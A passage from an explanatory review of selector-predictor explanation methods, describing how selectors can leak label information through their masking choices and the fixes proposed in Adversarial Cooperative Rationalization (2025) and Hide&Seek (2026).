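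The prompt may have contributed to this result, because its instructions were to include all the words the model had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. The reviews followed a single template, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often language models leave out such words in ordinary text.

### Repairs proposed in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, studied the same problem in systems that select an excerpt from a text and classify the text from that excerpt alone. The selector determines which excerpts the predictor receives, and this can make a meaningless pattern predictive. In one case, the selector chose only a full stop to explain why a beer review was positive. Earlier work had treated the excerpts as if they showed how the words relate to the label in the original data.

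Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick 10% of each beer review, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these excerpts was about 95% accurate on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same excerpts, so the excerpts contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to false correlations that the selector created. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training examples.

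Their fix adds an "attacker", a network trained to select excerpts that make the predictor output the wrong class. If a full stop leads the predictor to output "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give equal probabilities to all classes for such excerpts. In tests on six text and two graph data sets, this method selected better excerpts than other recent methods of the same kind.

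*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) focuses on the fixed value that usually replaces a missing feature. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cold weather and iced drink sales in warm weather. If the selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The predictions stay as accurate with one fewer feature, so training favours this solution.

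They prove that the selector can leave out such a feature without losing accuracy at least as often as the feature's most common case occurs. If warm and cold days are equally common, the selector can leave it out at least half the time. Their experiments used artificial data sets like those of Jethani and colleagues, with two equally likely cases. INVASE selected the control-flow feature for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, while REAL-X and the new method, also called Hide&Seek, both had a median of 100%.

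Hide&Seek replaces missing values with random values from the data, so no special number marks a missing feature. It also mixes the original and random values in varying proportions, so the selector and predictor can train together without yes-or-no decisions. Training and explaining 10,000 examples each took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the random values follow the correct distribution given the features that remain. Their argument treats the selected subset as fixed, but the selector can choose when to replace a value. Suppose a fair bit is independent of the output, and the selector keeps it when it matches the output and replaces it with a new random bit otherwise. The bit then matches the output 75% of the time, which gives the predictor 0.19 bits of information that wasn't in the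 original feature.

This is a much weaker channel than a fixed replacement value, and training may not favor it when selecting a relevant feature saves more bits. In the tests with correlated features, Hide&Seek still selected the control-flow feature for more than 99% of inputs. It did less well on real credit card data with artificial labels. When the labels included a control-flow feature, it found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.
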